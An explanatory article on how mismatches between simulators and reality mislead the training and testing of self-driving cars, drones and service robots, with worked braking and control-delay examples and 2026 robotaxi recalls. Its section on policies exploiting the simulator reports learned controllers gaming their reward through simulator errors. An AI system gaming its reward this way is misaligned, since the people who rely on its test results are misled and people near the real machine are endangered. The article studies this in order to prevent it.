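# How mismatches between simulation and reality endanger self-driving cars, drones and service robots

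## What simulation is used for, and how it can mislead

Self-driving cars, drones and service robots run software that turns sensor readings into movement. Developers train and test much of that software in simulators, which are programs that compute how a machine, its sensors and its surroundings would behave. No simulator matches the world exactly. Engineers call the difference between what happens in a simulator and in the corresponding real situation the *reality gap*, or the sim-to-real gap. Because of it, a machine can do well in simulation and badly in reality, or the reverse.

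### What a simulator computes

A driving simulator advances time in short steps and repeats the same calculations at each one. It starts from a description of the road, buildings and lighting, then moves the other vehicles and pedestrians. It calculates what the car's cameras and other sensors would register and passes those signals to the driving software, which returns a command. Finally, it calculates how the car would move in response, and the next step begins from the new position.

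AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, splits this work among separate programs for rendering, traffic, driving, control and physics, and a central program runs the loop. It came with about 900 scenes, each 20 seconds long, which NVIDIA reconstructed from real drives. Simulators for robot arms work the same way on a finer scale. In several benchmarks that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, the physics advances 2 or 4 milliseconds at a time, so one robot action spans tens of steps.

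*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, at its simplest, as two approximations. One is a model of motion, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the machine and its surroundings will be in state s′ next, given the present state s and the action a. The other is a model of sensing, O(z | s), which gives the probability of a sensor reading z in state s. The real world has its own T and O, which nobody can write down in full.

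### Training and testing

Developers use simulators in two ways. The first is to train a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a training program runs the policy, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that later runs score higher. This takes a great many runs, but modern graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once. Aljalbout and colleagues credit that scale with breakthroughs in walking robots and agile flight. Policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing.

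Developers also use simulation to test a finished system, running the software through chosen situations and checking whether it passes. A simulator error during training becomes part of the policy the system learns, while an error during testing distorts the test results.

Developers probably couldn't do without either use. Road tests alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a car's fatality rate is comparable to a human driver's, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies of the problem. A software change can require fresh evidence, and road testing exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find. In a simulator, developers can make a child run out from between parked cars ten thousand times, at slightly different speeds and distances, without hurting anyone.

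### Six places where the gap can open

A simulator can model a car's brakes accurately but its camera poorly, although people often speak of the reality gap as one quantity. The mapping study therefore divides a driving test into six components, which also apply fairly well to drones and service robots. Most of the examples below come from Aljalbout and colleagues.

- Scenario: the road or building, and conditions such as weather. Simulated ground is often cleaner and smoother than real ground, because irregular terrain costs computing time.
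- Actors: other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Simulated people tend to follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, while real people hesitate, turn back and behave irrationally.
- Perception: the sensors and what they deliver. Many simulated cameras leave out lens flare and the distortion that a real image sensor produces when it reads out a moving scene line by line.
- Localization: the machine's estimate of its own position. Simulated satellite navigation often ignores multipath, the error that arises when signals bounce off buildings on their way to the receiver.
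- Actuation: steering, braking, throttle and the resulting motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical steering commands to a small model car and to its simulated twin. The real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 m, and the simulated ones were 0.81 m tighter. Right turns differed by only 0.16 m, so the researchers suspect that someone had tuned the simulated car on right turns.
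- Computer and control: the hardware and software that carry out the driving decisions. A simulator may apply each command at once, where real electronics add delay. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second.

A large mismatch need not matter. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap from what they call the performance gap, which for a policy π is

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

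where J is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect over a run, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that tolerates a range of conditions can have a small performance gap even in a crude simulator. Conversely, a small mismatch in the wrong place can decide a test. The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives the contrast: more realistic images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a slight timing error can reverse the verdict when the car is close to the point at which it must brake.

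### How a small error grows

What a test reveals depends heavily on whether it lets errors build up. Suppose a developer plays recorded camera footage to driving software and compares its steering commands with those of the human driver. If the software steers slightly wide, the footage carries on as before, so the error doesn't affect what the software sees next. In a *closed loop*, the machine's actions change what it senses next, so a car that steers slightly wide sees the following bend from the wrong place and must choose its next command from there. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) scores driving policies in closed loop because a small planning error can alter later observations, encounters with other road users and the level of risk.

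The simulator's own errors can also accumulate. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this in a neural network that predicts the state of a four-legged robot a fiftieth of a second ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next one. Networks trained only on single steps were more accurate than the standard version one step ahead, but after 100 steps, or two seconds, their errors were 2.6 times as large. Similarly, a network pruned of 30% of its weights kept 90% of its skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. Singh, an independent researcher working alone, used simulated recordings and no physical robot, so the figures measure drift from those recordings rather than from a real machine. They are still a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure given without a time span.

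A closed loop can also correct errors if the controller keeps comparing the machine's position with a target. When the model car and its simulated twin both steered towards fixed waypoints, their paths differed by roughly 0.1 m on the gentler routes, but by 0.38 m on a sharp turn. Whether feedback reduces or amplifies a mismatch depends on the controller and on how close the machine is to its limits.

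### From simulation to open operation

Developers usually move from a fully simulated world to a public road in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones. The table uses car-testing terms, but the same steps exist for other machines.

| Type of test | Sensor data | The machine's motion | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real | Wholly or partly simulated |
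| Mixed-reality test | Real, with virtual objects inserted | Real | Real place, some virtual objects |
| Track test | Real | Real | Real and staged |
| Open operation | Real | Real | Real and uncontrolled |

Every setup in the table runs the real driving or flight software. Another method, hardware-in-the-loop testing, feeds simulated inputs to a physical component on a bench, such as the car's control computer.

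The tests in the middle rows combine a physical car with a simulator. In the model-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues, a motion-capture system tracked the car about 100 times a second and sent its position to the simulator, which placed a virtual car at the same spot. For a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the simulator then drew everything the car's camera would see from that spot in a virtual room, and the car's software received these images while the car drove around a real room. For a mixed-reality test, the simulator drew only the obstacle, and the researchers pasted it into the live camera image. They used depth measurements to keep whichever surface was nearer at each pixel, so that a virtual box could hide a real wall behind it.

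Tests become harder to run safely and cheaply as they become more realistic. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), which describes a mixed-reality system for full-size cars, lists the requirements for a good test as realistic sensors, realistic physics, closed-loop interaction, safety and ease of use. According to the survey *Simulation to Reality* (2025), full-size vehicles offer the most realism, but they are the most expensive to run, need a lot of space and can do real harm when a test goes wrong. Miniature vehicles are a cheaper compromise, but success with a model car does not show that a two-tonne car will behave the same way.

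The names of the test types are also less precise than they appear in the table. In the model-car study, the driving software ran on a desktop workstation even in the runs classed as fully real, which kept the comparison fair but left out the delays of an on-board computer. A reader of any test report can learn more by checking which of the six components were real than by relying on the name of the test type.

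GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN technical regulation that would require virtual, track and real-world testing of automated cars. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria.

### False confidence and false alarm

A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. *False confidence* occurs when the machine passes in the simulator but would fail in reality. A *false alarm* occurs when it fails in the simulator but would pass in reality. The performance gap G does not distinguish between them because it measures only the size of the disagreement.

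In the model-car study, a driving system that used depth measurements to find obstacles failed in four of eight real runs on a track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. It never failed in simulation. When the researchers gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, the real failures disappeared, so the problem was in perception. The simulation had given false confidence because its simulated sensor was too accurate.

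A second system, which steered directly from camera images, did the opposite on the same track, passing all five real runs and failing all five simulated ones. But in another room, with an unfamiliar floor and background, it failed all three real runs and passed every simulated one. For the same software, the simulator was too strict in one room and too lenient in the other. These were only a few runs with a toy-sized car, but I think most engineers would agree that they rule out the assumption that a given simulator is consistently too strict or too lenient and can be corrected for.

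Errors in a simulator's physics engine can cause false alarms. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues analysed, a robot policy placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped with the basket's thin wall, and removed the supposed overlap in a single step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, it flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Of the policy's 44 failures on five such container tasks, 40 contained an ejection like this. The ejections probably did not cause all 40 failures, because replaying the affected episodes with the ejection suppressed raised the success rate only from 83.1% to 87.3%.

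A wrong verdict can cause three kinds of harm. The first is degraded performance, as when a gripper lets objects slip because the simulated contact was too simple. The second is inefficient operation, where the machine does the job but wastes time or energy. For example, a robot may freeze or slow down because of communication delays that the simulator left out. The third is danger to people, property or the machine itself. False confidence can lead to any of these. A false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time, although a developer who tries to fix a nonexistent fault may well end up with a car that brakes for no reason.

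### When a policy exploits the simulator

Because training searches for whatever raises the reward, it can exploit simulator errors that a test would encounter only by chance. If simulated floors grip a little better than real ones, a walking policy that relies on the extra grip will score higher than one that does not, and the training program will keep it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can achieve excellent results in simulation simply by exploiting such inaccuracies, and that running those policies on a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

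*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a swimming robot, used a simplified simulator that took its coefficients from moderate swimming motions and left out effects such as the shedding of vortices. The simulator was reliable only for motions of roughly that kind. The reward did not account for this limit, so "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The study presents this as an interpretation that its experiments do not prove. It suggests restricting the robot's control policy to motions that the simulator gets right.

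Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to train in. Singh retrained 18 copies of the walking-robot simulator on new data, and all 18 then predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of them failed when Singh ran them in a separate physics model. The policies may have exploited errors in the simulators, though other explanations are possible. A policy's score in the simulator that trained it is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere, because any error the policy relies on is also present in the test.

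## Finding which simulator errors make a self-driving car dangerous

A driving simulator contains too many small inaccuracies for a developer to remove them all. The dangerous ones hide a fault that would make the real car react too late, or react to something that isn't there. Research gives limited help in identifying them. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, and 61 of these combine several kinds of measurement, such as the accuracy of sensor data and the behaviour of the car. But combining measurements does not establish which mismatch changed a test result. A developer can instead start from an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work back to the quantities that determine whether it happens.

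### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian comes into view, standing in its lane. The car needs a certain distance to stop:

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, μ is the grip between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. The tyres can slow the car with a force of at most μ times its weight, and that force must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass m cancels out, so a heavy car stops in the same distance as a light one with the same grip.

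The simulator assumes a delay of 0.2 s and a grip of 0.8:

- Distance during the delay: 15 × 0.2 = 3.0 m
- Braking distance: 225 / (2 × 0.8 × 9.81) = 14.3 m
- Total: 17.3 m

The real car has a delay of 0.35 s, and the real road gives a grip of 0.6:

- Distance during the delay: 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 m
- Braking distance: 225 / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) = 19.1 m
- Total: 24.4 m

Now put the pedestrian 17.3 m ahead, exactly where the simulated car just stops. The real car uses up 5.25 m before its brakes act, which leaves about 12.1 m for braking. Its speed on reaching the pedestrian follows from the same energy balance:

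v_hit² = v² − 2μg × (braking distance available) = 225 − 11.77 × 12.08 ≈ 82.8

The car therefore hits the pedestrian at about 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) in a test it passed in simulation. Changing one value at a time shows how much each error contributes.

| Values that differ from the simulator's | Delay | Grip | Stopping distance | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 0.8 | 17.3 m | 0 |
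| Delay only | 0.35 s | 0.8 | 19.6 m | 5.9 m/s |
| Grip only | 0.2 s | 0.6 | 22.1 m | 7.5 m/s |
| Both | 0.35 s | 0.6 | 24.4 m | 9.1 m/s |

The delay error adds only 2.25 m to the stopping distance, but the car is still travelling at 5.9 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. Under steady braking, a car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so having slightly too little room to stop can cause a serious impact.

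The error to measure first depends on the vehicle's speed. The extra stopping distance caused by delay grows in proportion to speed, while the extra distance caused by poor grip grows with the square of speed. With these numbers, the two are equal at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A developer of a slow shuttle should therefore measure the delay first, and a developer of a motorway car should start with grip. At 30 m/s, the real car would need 23.6 m more to stop than the simulated one.

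The choice of test scenarios also matters. Both cars stop for a pedestrian 30 m away, and both hit one 10 m away. Their outcomes differ only when the pedestrian is between 17.3 and 24.4 m away. Tests with pedestrians at 10, 15, 25 and 30 m would therefore miss the problem, because the simulator and the road would give the same result every time.

If the errors were in the opposite direction, the simulator would report a collision at 9.1 m/s that the real car would avoid.

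### Tyres and brakes

The formula treats grip as a single number, but real grip depends on the road surface, water, temperature and tyre wear, and can change within a car's length. If the left wheels are on ice and the right wheels are on dry tarmac, hard braking can swing the car sideways. A simulator can't reproduce that with any single grip value for the whole road.

Slopes and brake hardware have smaller effects, but they can still lengthen the braking distance. With a grip of 0.6, a 5% downhill slope adds about 1.7 m to the braking distance at 15 m/s. Brakes also take time to reach full force. If the force builds up evenly over 0.3 s, the car travels about 2.2 m further than it would with instant brakes, which is nearly the whole delay error in the example. A developer who measures the delay only until the computer sends its command will miss this extra distance.

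Training can make a simulator's overestimate of grip more dangerous, because the policy may learn to rely on the extra grip and brake too late on a real road. Running the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator can expose the error, provided the track includes wet and worn surfaces.

### Delay and the car's own computer

The delay t includes the time needed for the sensor to capture the scene, for the software to recognise the pedestrian and choose a response, and for the command to reach the brakes. A lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, may sweep its surroundings ten times a second, so its latest measurement of the pedestrian can be a tenth of a second old. At 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 m in that time.

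The average delay can also be misleading. If a computer usually responds in 0.2 s but occasionally takes 0.5 s, a car moving at 15 m/s travels an extra 4.5 m before it reacts to the slow response. Some simulators can pause their clock until the driving software has responded, which makes runs repeatable but completely hides slow responses.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, each from a different company, across six countries. One of them said that software simulation may be enough for some driving functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays, which require tests with the physical computer or vehicle.

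Another interviewee, a senior engineer at a technology company in the UK, said that the neural network in the car may differ from the one engineers developed. A car's computer has limited memory and processing power, so engineers convert and compress the network before installing it. They can store its numbers less precisely (quantization), remove some of its connections (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). Each method can change the network's output.

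Suppose the software counts an object as a pedestrian when the network's confidence reaches 0.50. For a distant, half-hidden pedestrian, the original network gives 0.52 and the compressed one gives 0.48. The compressed network would still find almost every pedestrian in a test set, because most score well above the threshold, so its average accuracy might barely change. But if it detects this pedestrian three frames later than the original, at ten frames a second, a car moving at 15 m/s will have travelled another 4.5 m.

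A simulation that ran the original network therefore tested a different system from the one on the road. Song and colleagues report that companies repeat their simulated tests after compression. This should catch many changes in what the network recognises, but it won't catch changes in timing unless the tests also use the car's computer or a good model of it.

The study's sample was small, and seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also relied on what people told them and didn't inspect any company's tests. The interviews are good evidence that experienced engineers see these problems, but they can't establish how common or how large the problems are.

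### Cameras, lidar and radar

The same interviewees said that simulators badly reproduce materials, reflections, lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour, and that simplified scenes can leave out objects that turn out to matter. They considered perception especially difficult to test, because so many physical conditions influence it and its errors carry over into planning and control.

These effects differ between sensors. Cameras record light, lidar sends out laser pulses, and radar sends out radio waves, which pass through smoke and fog much better than light does. The table gives some typical cases.

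| Condition | What the real sensors may register | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | The camera image turns white around the sun, and objects there lose their outlines | The car misses a pedestrian or a traffic light |
| Wet or polished surfaces | Laser pulses bounce away, or return by an indirect path | Part of the scene is missing, or an object appears in the wrong place |
| Spray behind a lorry | Droplets reflect laser pulses and cover the camera lens | The car brakes for a phantom obstacle, or misses the vehicle ahead |
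| Smoke | Particles block the camera's view and scatter laser pulses | People and vehicles disappear, or the smoke looks solid |
| Metal barriers and bridges | Radar echoes arrive from several directions | A phantom vehicle appears, or the software dismisses a real one as a stray echo |

Leaving a single effect out of a simulator can create false confidence by hiding two opposite faults. A simulator that doesn't model spray will pass software that fails to detect a lorry through spray, and also software that brakes hard behind every lorry on a wet day.

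Developers can make a car more dangerous by tuning its software in a simulator with the wrong amount of sensor noise. Suppose the software brakes only after it has found an object in three successive lidar sweeps, a tenth of a second apart. This filter removes many phantom obstacles, but a car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 m during the wait for the two extra sweeps. If the simulator has too little noise, the filter looks unnecessary, and a developer who removes it will get phantom braking on the road. With too much noise, the developer may make the filter require more sweeps, and the real car will brake late.

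Looking at simulated images is a poor way to judge which errors matter, because making the images more realistic may not change how the car behaves. A person may notice odd colours first, even though the driving software may depend on the edge of a lane marking. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed found it hard to judge how realistic simulated images and lidar data were.

The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator that tells the planning software exactly where every object is can be adequate for testing whether the car gives way at a roundabout, but not whether the camera will detect a cyclist against the sun. Calling a simulator "accurate" therefore means little unless the developer also states what it is accurate enough to test. Several interviewees hoped for more from newer techniques, including driving worlds generated by neural networks, but reflections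 and physical materials remain difficult to simulate.

### Floodwater and smoke in two recalls

Two recalls in 2026 involved conditions that are hard to simulate. In both of the required reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, the field for the cause is blank and simulation isn't mentioned. The reports are evidence that the cars handled those conditions badly, but not that a simulator was at fault.

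The first concerned 3,791 driving systems from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. UPI (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas.

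A test of perception alone would have missed this fault, because the car detected the water but its software chose to slow down instead of stopping. To show the danger, a simulator would need to calculate how deep water lifts a car as well as how it reduces grip. If it treated the flood only as a slippery road, the car would take longer to stop but would never be washed away. As a rough example, if the underside of a two-tonne car covers 8 m², every 10 cm that the water rises above it lifts the car with a force equal to the weight of 0.8 tonnes. At 25 cm the car floats, at least until water leaks in, and its tyres can no longer brake or steer.

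On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It had applied these limits to all affected vehicles by the time it filed the report on 6 May. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report. Restricting where and when the cars drive is a sensible response to a hazard the software can't yet handle, but it depends on predicting where the water will be.

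The second recall covered 105 robotaxis from Zoox, which Amazon owns. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene that emergency crews had not marked off with cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, and released new software to the fleet on 15 July.

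This event combined a missed hazard with hard braking. It also shows that simulated smoke must affect each sensor differently, not just appear as a grey cloud in the camera image, and that some simulated fire scenes must have no cones because nobody has put them out yet. If every simulated emergency has neat rows of cones, the software may learn to recognise the cones instead of the emergency. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that shortly before Zoox announced the recall, the head of US road safety had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

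### Road users who don't react, or always give way

A simulator also has to simulate how other road users move. One method, which Song and colleagues found in use in the industry, is to replay a recording of real traffic. The recorded movements are realistic, but they were responses to the car that made the recording. If the software under test drives differently, the replayed road users don't react to the difference.

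For example, suppose the recording car drove at a steady 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind it. In the simulation, the software slows to 10 m/s because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. The replayed car behind keeps going at 15 m/s and hits the slower car about four seconds later. Almost any real driver would have slowed down, so this is a false alarm. But discarding all such rear-end collisions as simulator errors would also discard the real ones that needless braking can cause.

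Replay can also produce false confidence. In the recording, another motorist may have let the human driver merge after the human driver waved or flashed the headlights. In the replay, that motorist leaves the same gap even if the software gives no signal.

Another method is to control the other road users with simple rules so that they do react, but they may react too well. Suppose the self-driving car pulls out at a steady 5 m/s, 20 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Until the other driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. A simulated driver who brakes at once can avoid a collision by decelerating at 2.5 m/s². A driver who takes one second to react has 10 m left and must brake twice as hard, at 5 m/s². A driver who takes 1.5 seconds has 5 m left and would need 10 m/s², more than the 7.8 m/s² that tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can provide.

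If simulated drivers always brake instantly, pulling out into a small gap is safe every time in the simulator, and a policy trained there can learn to do it to save time. If the simulated drivers never give way, the policy may instead learn to wait at a junction until the road is empty, holding up the traffic behind it. Rerunning the same scenario with slower and less attentive drivers is a useful check. If delaying another driver's reaction by half a second turns a pass into a collision, the pass depended more on that driver's quick reaction than on how well the car drove.

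Some recalls involved this kind of interaction, although their defect descriptions do not mention simulation. CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025) lists a Zoox recall over wrong predictions of the movement of another vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped. The driver of such a vehicle may be giving way or may be about to pull out, an ambiguity that rarely arises with a simulated driver who follows a fixed rule.

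Another Zoox recall concerned a person lying right next to a car that had stopped or almost stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the car could in rare cases lose track of the person and drive off. A simulator can't test for this if its pedestrians only stand and walk. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which its car followed a traffic officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. To reproduce that case, a simulator needs an officer whose instructions still apply when the officer is out of the car's view.

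### Phantom obstacles and hard braking

A car that brakes for something that isn't there can hurt people without hitting anything. In 2026, TechCrunch reported on US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) injury records for people who sat in Waymo and Zoox test cars. Sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

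According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no apparent reason. Zoox drivers described abrupt stops, some for road debris that did not exist. Drivers told TechCrunch that Zoox's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

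Not all of the injuries came from phantom obstacles. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that some of Waymo's occurred in service depots, and that some of Zoox's abrupt stops happened because its driving system shut down after an internal fault. Zoox also said that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* points out that the OSHA data are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow. None of these accounts mentions simulation, so they can't show whether the companies' simulators would have predicted the stops.

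A simulated test needs to measure more than collisions. A car that stops hard on an empty simulated road would still pass a test that counts only collisions. Song and colleagues report that some companies already measure comfort, and a limit on unnecessary braking would catch more of these faults.

A phantom stop, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, can also cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Suppose a car doing 15 m/s makes a full emergency stop on a road with a grip of 0.8. Another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react before braking equally hard. The second car covers 22.5 m before it begins to slow and hits the stationary car at about 11 m/s, which is faster than the impact with the pedestrian in the first example.

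Such faults are easy to miss in a simulator because they can be extremely rare per frame and still common across a fleet. If a car's software processes ten frames a second and detects a false obstacle once in ten million frames, it will do so about once every 278 hours. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would, between them, brake for nothing about 36 times a day. A developer could run thousands of 20-second scenes without seeing the fault, even if the simulator reproduced it perfectly.

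Stopping can be dangerous even when it hurts nobody directly, because a stopped car can block others, such as an ambulance. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in the Chinese city of Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. A simulator that tests one car at a time and ends the run when the car stops would miss the effects on traffic behind it.

The figures on collisions are much more favourable. Engadget cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in the previous year. Both findings can be true, because a sudden stop can sprain someone's neck without a crash. A developer who makes the software more cautious to reduce collisions further should check that it does not cause more of these stops.

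### Separating the causes of one failure

Different errors can lead to the same accident. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its driving system because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may occur together: the car may fail to recognise the zone, or it may give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Testing for the first failure requires better simulated cones, signs and sensors. These would not help with the second, which requires more realistic conflicts between hazards.

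A developer can separate such causes by replacing one part of the simulation at a time with the correct information. If the simulated car stays out of the zone when the planning software receives the exact position of every cone, perception is the likely cause. If the car still enters, perception can't be the only problem. In the model-car study, the same kind of substitution showed that perception caused the missed obstacles. The developer can then introduce the real delay, the real grip and more realistic traffic one at a time to see which changes the outcome.

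Testing the errors in combination is also useful, because a car with some safety margin may cope with each one alone. If the pedestrian in the first example stood 23 m away, the car would stop in time with only the real delay or only the real grip, but not with both.

The search is also harder because the same simulated test can give different results on repeated runs. Real vehicles can be inconsistent too: one engineer told Song and colleagues about critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce. If a car passes seven runs out of ten before a change to the simulator, a single pass afterwards is very little evidence that the change had an effect. Even if it had none, the car would pass three runs in a row about a third of the time.

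## Finding which simulator errors make a drone dangerous

A self-driving car in trouble can usually brake to a stop, but a multirotor drone, which is lifted by several propellers, stays up only while its motors push enough air down to support its weight. If the motors stop at a height of 66 m, the drone hits the ground in about four seconds. The closest equivalent to a car's stop is an early landing, which requires working motors, a correct height reading and a clear patch of ground.

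A multirotor can't stay level without constant correction. When it tilts, its thrust pushes it sideways, and little in its shape brings it level again. The flight controller has to measure the tilt many times a second and correct it by changing the speed of individual motors. A timing error that lengthens a car's stopping distance can therefore make a drone lose control.

### How an unmodelled delay makes a drone unstable

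When a gust rocks a drone, the controller counters each tilt with a push in the opposite direction. The push always comes slightly late because the sensors, computer and motors all take time to respond. This delay hardly matters when the drone rocks slowly, but when it rocks quickly, the push may arrive after the drone has already swung the other way and make the swing larger.

Engineers measure this lateness in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of rocking. A correction that arrives an extra half-cycle late, or 180 degrees, pushes in exactly the wrong direction. Two numbers describe how close a controller is to that point:

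- The *crossover frequency* is the rocking frequency at which a disturbance comes back the same size after one trip around the loop of sensor, computer, motors and airframe. In a typical loop, slower disturbances come back larger and faster ones come back smaller.
- The *phase margin* is the extra lateness, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at the crossover frequency before its corrections arrive 180 degrees late.

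Take a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s and a phase margin of 45 degrees. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 10 rad/s means about 1.6 cycles per second. The loop's corrections are already 135 degrees late at that frequency. An extra delay of T seconds adds

extra lateness = crossover frequency × T

in radians. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 50 ms, the real drone loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, and only 16 degrees remain. The full 45 degrees equals 0.785 radians, so a delay of 0.785 / 10 = 0.0785 s, or about 79 ms, uses up the whole margin. With any longer delay, each swing is larger than the last, until the motors reach their limits or the drone turns over.

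The drone becomes harder to control well before that. At the crossover frequency, feedback multiplies the effect of a gust by 1 / (2 sin(φ/2)), where φ is the phase margin. The factor is 1.3 at 45 degrees and 3.5 at 16 degrees, so the drone with the hidden delay rocks about 2.7 times as far in the same gust. In still air, the fault might cause only a slight wobble.

The same 50 ms affects fast loops much more than slow ones:

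| Crossover frequency | Phase margin lost to a 50 ms delay | Delay that uses up a 45-degree margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 6 degrees | 393 ms |
| 10 rad/s | 29 degrees | 79 ms |
| 30 rad/s | 86 degrees | 26 ms |

A developer should therefore measure delays first in the fastest loop, which usually controls tilt or rotation. Making the controller gentler lowers the crossover frequency and leaves more room for delay, but the drone then resists gusts less well. A presentation by OSU and MathWorks (2026) describes an automatic tuning method that sets limits on phase margin, crossover frequency and resistance to disturbances. These limits protect the drone only if the model includes the real delays.

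Motor lag has a similar effect. A motor can't change speed instantly, and a common simplified model gives it a time constant τ, the time it needs to complete about 63% of a change in speed. At a frequency ω, this adds a phase lag of arctan(ωτ), or 17 degrees for a 30 ms time constant at 10 rad/s. A radio link with a 20 ms delay adds another 11 degrees at that frequency. A simulator that omits both overstates the phase margin by 28 degrees.

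Engineers can look for such errors with a frequency sweep. They make the drone rock gently at a steadily rising frequency and compare its response with the simulator's. *Sub-Scale Testing for Validation of eVTOL Simulations and Analysis of Disturbance Rejection* (2026) used frequency sweeps and sudden gusts to check a simulation of a scaled-down quadrotor aircraft against flight data.

### Wind, nearby surfaces and battery voltage

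The force of the wind on a hovering drone grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. A simulator with a steady 5 m/s wind may match the day's average, but an 8 m/s gust pushes about 2.6 times as hard. Gusts also change direction around buildings and can hit one side of the drone before the other. Mehboob, Habel and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive SINDy*, note that wind is too nonlinear to model easily with equations. To make simulated wind more realistic, Novelli, Meloni and colleagues, in *An Extensible Drone Framework for In-flow Disturbance Analysis*, added the disturbed airflow of a city to Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator.

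Simulator errors affect small drones most. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), a review of drones that weigh less than 50 g, finds that they are highly susceptible to gusts and to vibration from their own motors. It adds that standard simulators often fail to capture these effects, so a policy that is robust in simulation can fail in flight.

A drone also disturbs the air around itself. Close to the ground, the air beneath a propeller can't escape freely, and the propeller produces more thrust for the same power. By a standard approximation from helicopter theory, the gain is about 7% when the propeller is one radius above the ground, and under 2% at twice that height. An extra 7% would accelerate a hovering drone upwards at 0.65 m/s² until the controller reduced the power. A simulator without this effect will predict a smoother landing than the real drone makes.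 If only half of the drone is above a roof or a table, the extra thrust acts on one side and tips it. Air thrown back by a nearby wall can also push a drone unevenly, and this is harder to express as a formula.

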